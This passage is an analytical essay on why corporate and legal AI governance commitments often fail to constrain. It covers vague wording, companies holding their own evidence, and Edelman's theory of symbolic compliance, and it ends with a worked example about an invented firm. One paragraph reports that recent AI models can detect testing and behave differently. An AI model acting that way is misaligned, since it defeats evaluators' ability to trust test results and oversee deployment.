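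| New York City's hiring law, from 2023 | If an employer posts a faulty audit, but seldom if it posts none | Employers and vendors | The employer | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | The city |

The second and third questions have almost the same answer in every row: whoever made the promise or had the duty holds most of the evidence and can decide to go ahead. The other answers vary more. Adding the answers up into a score would be misleading, because a commitment could do well on all five questions and still require very little.

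### Six ways to avoid constraint

The simplest way to avoid breaking a promise is to word it so vaguely that nothing would count as a breach. Most ethics principles and the EU guidelines have this weakness, as do parts of the White House commitments and the safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's rule that it must have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. New York's law avoids it by prescribing a formula. Google's weapons pledge and xAI's limit on how often a model may lie were also fairly precise. That did not stop Google from deleting the pledge or xAI from exempting a model that exceeded the limit, but it made both failures easier to see.

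In all seven cases, the party that made the promise also holds the evidence of whether it was kept, which is a problem. Selbst explains in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* why regulators can't easily avoid this. An impact assessment requires developers to examine a system's likely harms before using it and to document the results. Only the developers have the necessary information and expertise, so the regulator needs their cooperation and must leave them some discretion. Holding the evidence is therefore not a sign of bad faith, and it is more useful to ask how much of it a company must show to others. New York employers, for example, must publish their ratios, but they and their vendors keep the underlying data.

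Even the developers of the most advanced models may lack good evidence of how their models behave in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts these models with the software some American courts use in sentencing. A court could in principle order the maker of a sentencing tool to reveal how the tool works. But recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so publishing the test results might not show how a model behaves in use.

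Google's advisory council was the most obvious case of review without the power to stop a decision. The EU's assessment list also produced scores that nobody had to act on, and an audit in New York can reveal severe bias without obliging the employer to drop the tool. The White House commitments required no particular response to a bad test result. In most safety frameworks, the developer's own management makes the final decision. Most published principles set up no review at all. The weapons pledge was different because it ruled out a type of product regardless of what a reviewer thought.

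Several companies and employers could also choose the scope of their obligations. Employers in New York decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to need an audit. Users of the EU's list could skip questions, and Google defended the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". OpenAI promised to assign risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Google could have argued that the weapons pledge did not cover general-purpose tools. Google's council had no fixed agenda to narrow, and companies have less need to limit the scope of their ethics principles, which usually apply to everything they do but require little.

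A company can also escape a commitment by changing the text, if it controls that text. Google deleted its weapons pledge and closed its council, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Companies could not do this with the EU guidelines, the White House commitments or New York's law, but they had some control over the scope of all three, which can have the same effect. Under New York's law, for example, an employer can change its account of how it uses a hiring tool, even though it cannot change the legal definition of one.

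American regulation of medical devices offers a better way to handle changes. According to Rost, the Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer of an AI device specify in advance which changes it may make and which would need a new review. An AI developer could similarly be allowed to update its safety tests freely but need outside approval to weaken a threshold.

The final mechanism is a breach without consequence. The principles, the EU guidelines, the council, the weapons pledge and the White House commitments carried no formal penalties. New York can fine employers, but they have run little risk of having to pay. Safety frameworks had no penalties until California introduced them. Informal pressure sometimes achieved more, as when Google's employees helped end both its drone contract and its advisory council.

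Rost reaches a similar verdict on voluntary commitments by a different method. Rost rated six arrangements, used to govern AI or proposed as models for governing it, against six requirements from political theory, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. The voluntary commitments of leading AI developers failed four of the six, while the FDA's rules were rated "strong" on both accountability and correction. However, one person assigned all the ratings. The voluntary commitments also cover the most capable AI systems, so the comparison cannot show whether they did badly because they are voluntary or because such systems are hard to oversee.

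### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

New York's experience suggests that making a rule binding does not remove all six mechanisms. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this problem in American employment law. Edelman (2016) sets out the resulting theory in *Working Law*. Its technical name is "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what the law means. The process has four steps:

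1. Legislators pass an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but did not specify which policies or offices an employer needed in order to comply.
2. Organisations respond with visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some of these work, but others have no authority or exist mainly on paper.
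3. Managers and lawyers spread the structures and tell employers that they protect against lawsuits. An employer without them begins to look careless.
4. Judges start to mention the structures, then treat them as relevant, and finally accept them as evidence of compliance without asking whether they work.

Employers then learn from the court decisions that a visible structure is enough, and have less reason to build an effective one.

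Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to test whether that step affected who won. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 types of policy, office and practice. A judge counted as "deferring" to one of these structures if the judge used it as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

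In one such case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to report the harassment first to the supervisor himself and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the reporting requirement but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. After the researchers controlled for other features of the case, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. An employee with a 50% chance of winning something would instead have had about a 25% chance. The drop was almost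 as large as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

Judges might have decided for the employer first and cited its policies afterwards. Krieger and colleagues think this was rarely a conscious strategy, because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in a type of ruling in which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. But the researchers had only the written opinions and could not observe how the judges reached their decisions. Employers may also have cited their policies more often when the employee had weak evidence.

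The theory does not imply that every policy or office is a sham. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, backed by outside accountability, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a reply to *Working Law*, argues that the way managers reshape legal rules is not always detrimental.

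### How far AI governance fits the theory

The early steps have already appeared in AI. Legislators and regulators have used broad terms such as "substantially assist", companies have set up responsible AI offices, and vendors in New York have advertised audits as proof of fairness, although the law sets no passing score.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They had often made reviews, documentation and technical tools routine, but these routines did not reliably change products. Staff could best persuade product teams by presenting a change as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. Ethical problems that fitted neither description were harder to address, so the researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics".

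Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that AI policy is subject to the process Edelman described. They draw on Ari Waldman's work on privacy, where something similar happened. European data protection law lets companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" but barely defines them, so a company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to decide what counts. Deng and colleagues are more cautious, writing that such dynamics "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. They note that few studies had examined generative AI and call for research inside leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

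The evidence for the final step is thin, so caution seems right. New York's enforcement department found far fewer problems than the State Comptroller's staff did at the same companies. Edelman's theory would explain this if officials had accepted the mere presence of an audit as compliance. But the department blamed a shortage of resources, so its staff may not have looked closely. The EU's AI Act builds in a form of deference by presuming that companies following its technical standards comply, though the standards could still turn out to be demanding.

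The sequence also differs. Edelman's account begins with a law that employers had to interpret, but AI companies published principles and safety frameworks before most of the binding laws existed. California's law then built on those frameworks, so companies helped define compliance before a court had any law to interpret.

Courts have not yet decided enough AI cases to show whether judges will accept such documents uncritically. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could even have the opposite result, because the attorney general is using the company's internal policies against it. However, a state with investigators and subpoenas is a much stronger opponent than most plaintiffs. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and the ruling concerned something judges could not observe. A rejected job applicant who challenges an algorithm would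 often face both disadvantages.

### Two studies of what companies publish

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs of ethics-washing, or something close to it, in public documents. Wilfley and colleagues examined OpenAI's research publications as well as the articles on its website. They counted 75 groups of related terms by year, used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 17% of 180 publications, compared with 4% of the website articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

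Reading the passages prevented some misunderstandings. The website article that used "ethics" most often announced a new compliance officer, and the word appeared only in his previous job title at Uber. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017, but mostly in the technical sense of the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. In later years it more often referred to governance.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into "safety" and "alignment", and that this amounts to significant ethics-washing. Their evidence supports the first claim much better than the second, because they leave comparing OpenAI's statements with its practices to future research. The change of vocabulary may have made some promises easier to check, since OpenAI's safety framework contains thresholds that most ethics principles lack. The greater danger is that problems such as unfair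 treatment or lost jobs receive less attention when a company writes mainly about catastrophic risk.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, news reports and academic work. For each company, it examined which ethics structures existed, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened to the oversight.

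Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical influence, because authority, time or priorities have shifted against it. Frimpong defines ethics-washing as mainly an effort to look responsible. A company could therefore set up an ethics office sincerely and still suppress its influence later, without anyone deciding to do so. The office might have less time for each review as release dates became earlier, or lose the ability to take disputes to senior managers.

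All four companies had visible ethics structures. In Frimpong's account, Google divided responsibility among so many units that disputes were hard to resolve, competition left OpenAI less room for caution, and Meta often reacted to problems only after deployment. Microsoft had well-established rules and less visible conflict, but Frimpong still treats it as evidence that mature governance does not remove the risk. That conclusion is weak, because a lack of visible conflict could also mean that the rules worked. The closure of Microsoft's ethics and society team in 2023, which former members linked to competitive pressure, would have been stronger evidence.

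The comparison also cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies, so the comparison includes no company under less pressure. The idea of ethics suppression is still useful because it draws attention to how an office can lose power over time. But if ethics-washing is judged by its effect, a company engages in both when it keeps advertising oversight that no longer influences decisions.

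Frimpong acknowledges working alone and from public sources, which reveal little about confidential discussions or motives. They are also likely to miss many successes. If an ethics team persuades managers to abandon a product early, the public may never hear of it, whereas a firing or an angry resignation makes the news. Quiet failures are just as easy to miss. Public documents can show what a company promised and when it changed the wording, but rarely how often its reviewers prevailed.

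### Four explanations for the same record

Suppose Halden, the invented company that sells fraud-scoring software, promises in 2024 not to supply health insurers. In 2026 it deletes the promise and signs a contract with a health insurer. At least four explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What happened inside Halden | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Managers were already negotiating with a health insurer when they made the promise | Emails or draft contracts from before the announcement |
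| Weak design | The ethics council objected, but the sales team did not need its approval | The council's charter and minutes |
| Competitive pressure | Halden turned down two health insurers, then lost business to a rival that accepted them | Records of the refusals and of the managers' discussions after the loss |
| Honest change of mind | A trial found that the software wrongly accused fewer patients than human assessors did | Trial results from before the negotiations, and signs that Halden also acted on them where this cost it money |

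Evidence helps to separate these explanations only if it is more likely under some than under others. Suppose all four seem equally probable at first, at 25% each. The deleted promise leaves them there, because all four predict it. Now suppose an investigator would find emails planning to break the promise in 40% of insincere cases, but in only 2% of cases of each other kind. Finding such emails would raise the probability of insincerity to

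0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 3 × 0.02) ≈ 87%

Finding no incriminating email would lower the probability of insincerity only to about 17%, because many insincere managers would not put their plans in writing. The figures are invented, but they show why the absence of a leaked email is weak evidence of sincerity, even though finding one can be decisive.

Insincerity is hard to establish in the real cases. New York employers that kept their audits private, for example, may have feared lawsuits and not set out to deceive anyone. Weak design explains more than insincerity does, because Google's council, the EU guidelines and New York's law could all fail to restrain anyone even if everyone involved was honest.

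Competition had the clearest influence on the safety frameworks, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their rivals when they loosened their rules. A company can also honestly change its mind because of competition, and Anthropic's argument against pausing alone might be right even though it suits the company's business. One test is whether a company accepts the less convenient implications of its new belief. A developer that considers a pause useless unless its rivals pause too should support a binding rule that would make them all pause, and its lobbying records could show whether it does.

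Google's weapons pledge is the most mixed case. The company probably gave up some business because of it, which counts against the idea that the pledge was insincere from the start. By 2025 Google had both a commercial reason to drop the pledge and an argument about the security of democracies. Records of the internal debate could show which mattered more, especially if managers discussed particular military contracts before they settled on the new principles.

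Companies could collect much of the missing evidence as they work. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update even though a measure of bias exceeds its limit. Deng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Records from several years would be particularly useful because they would show when a company began overruling its reviewers. If it did so from the beginning, it probably gave them too little power or never meant the reviews to matter. If it started only after a rival's launch, competition is the more likely explanation.
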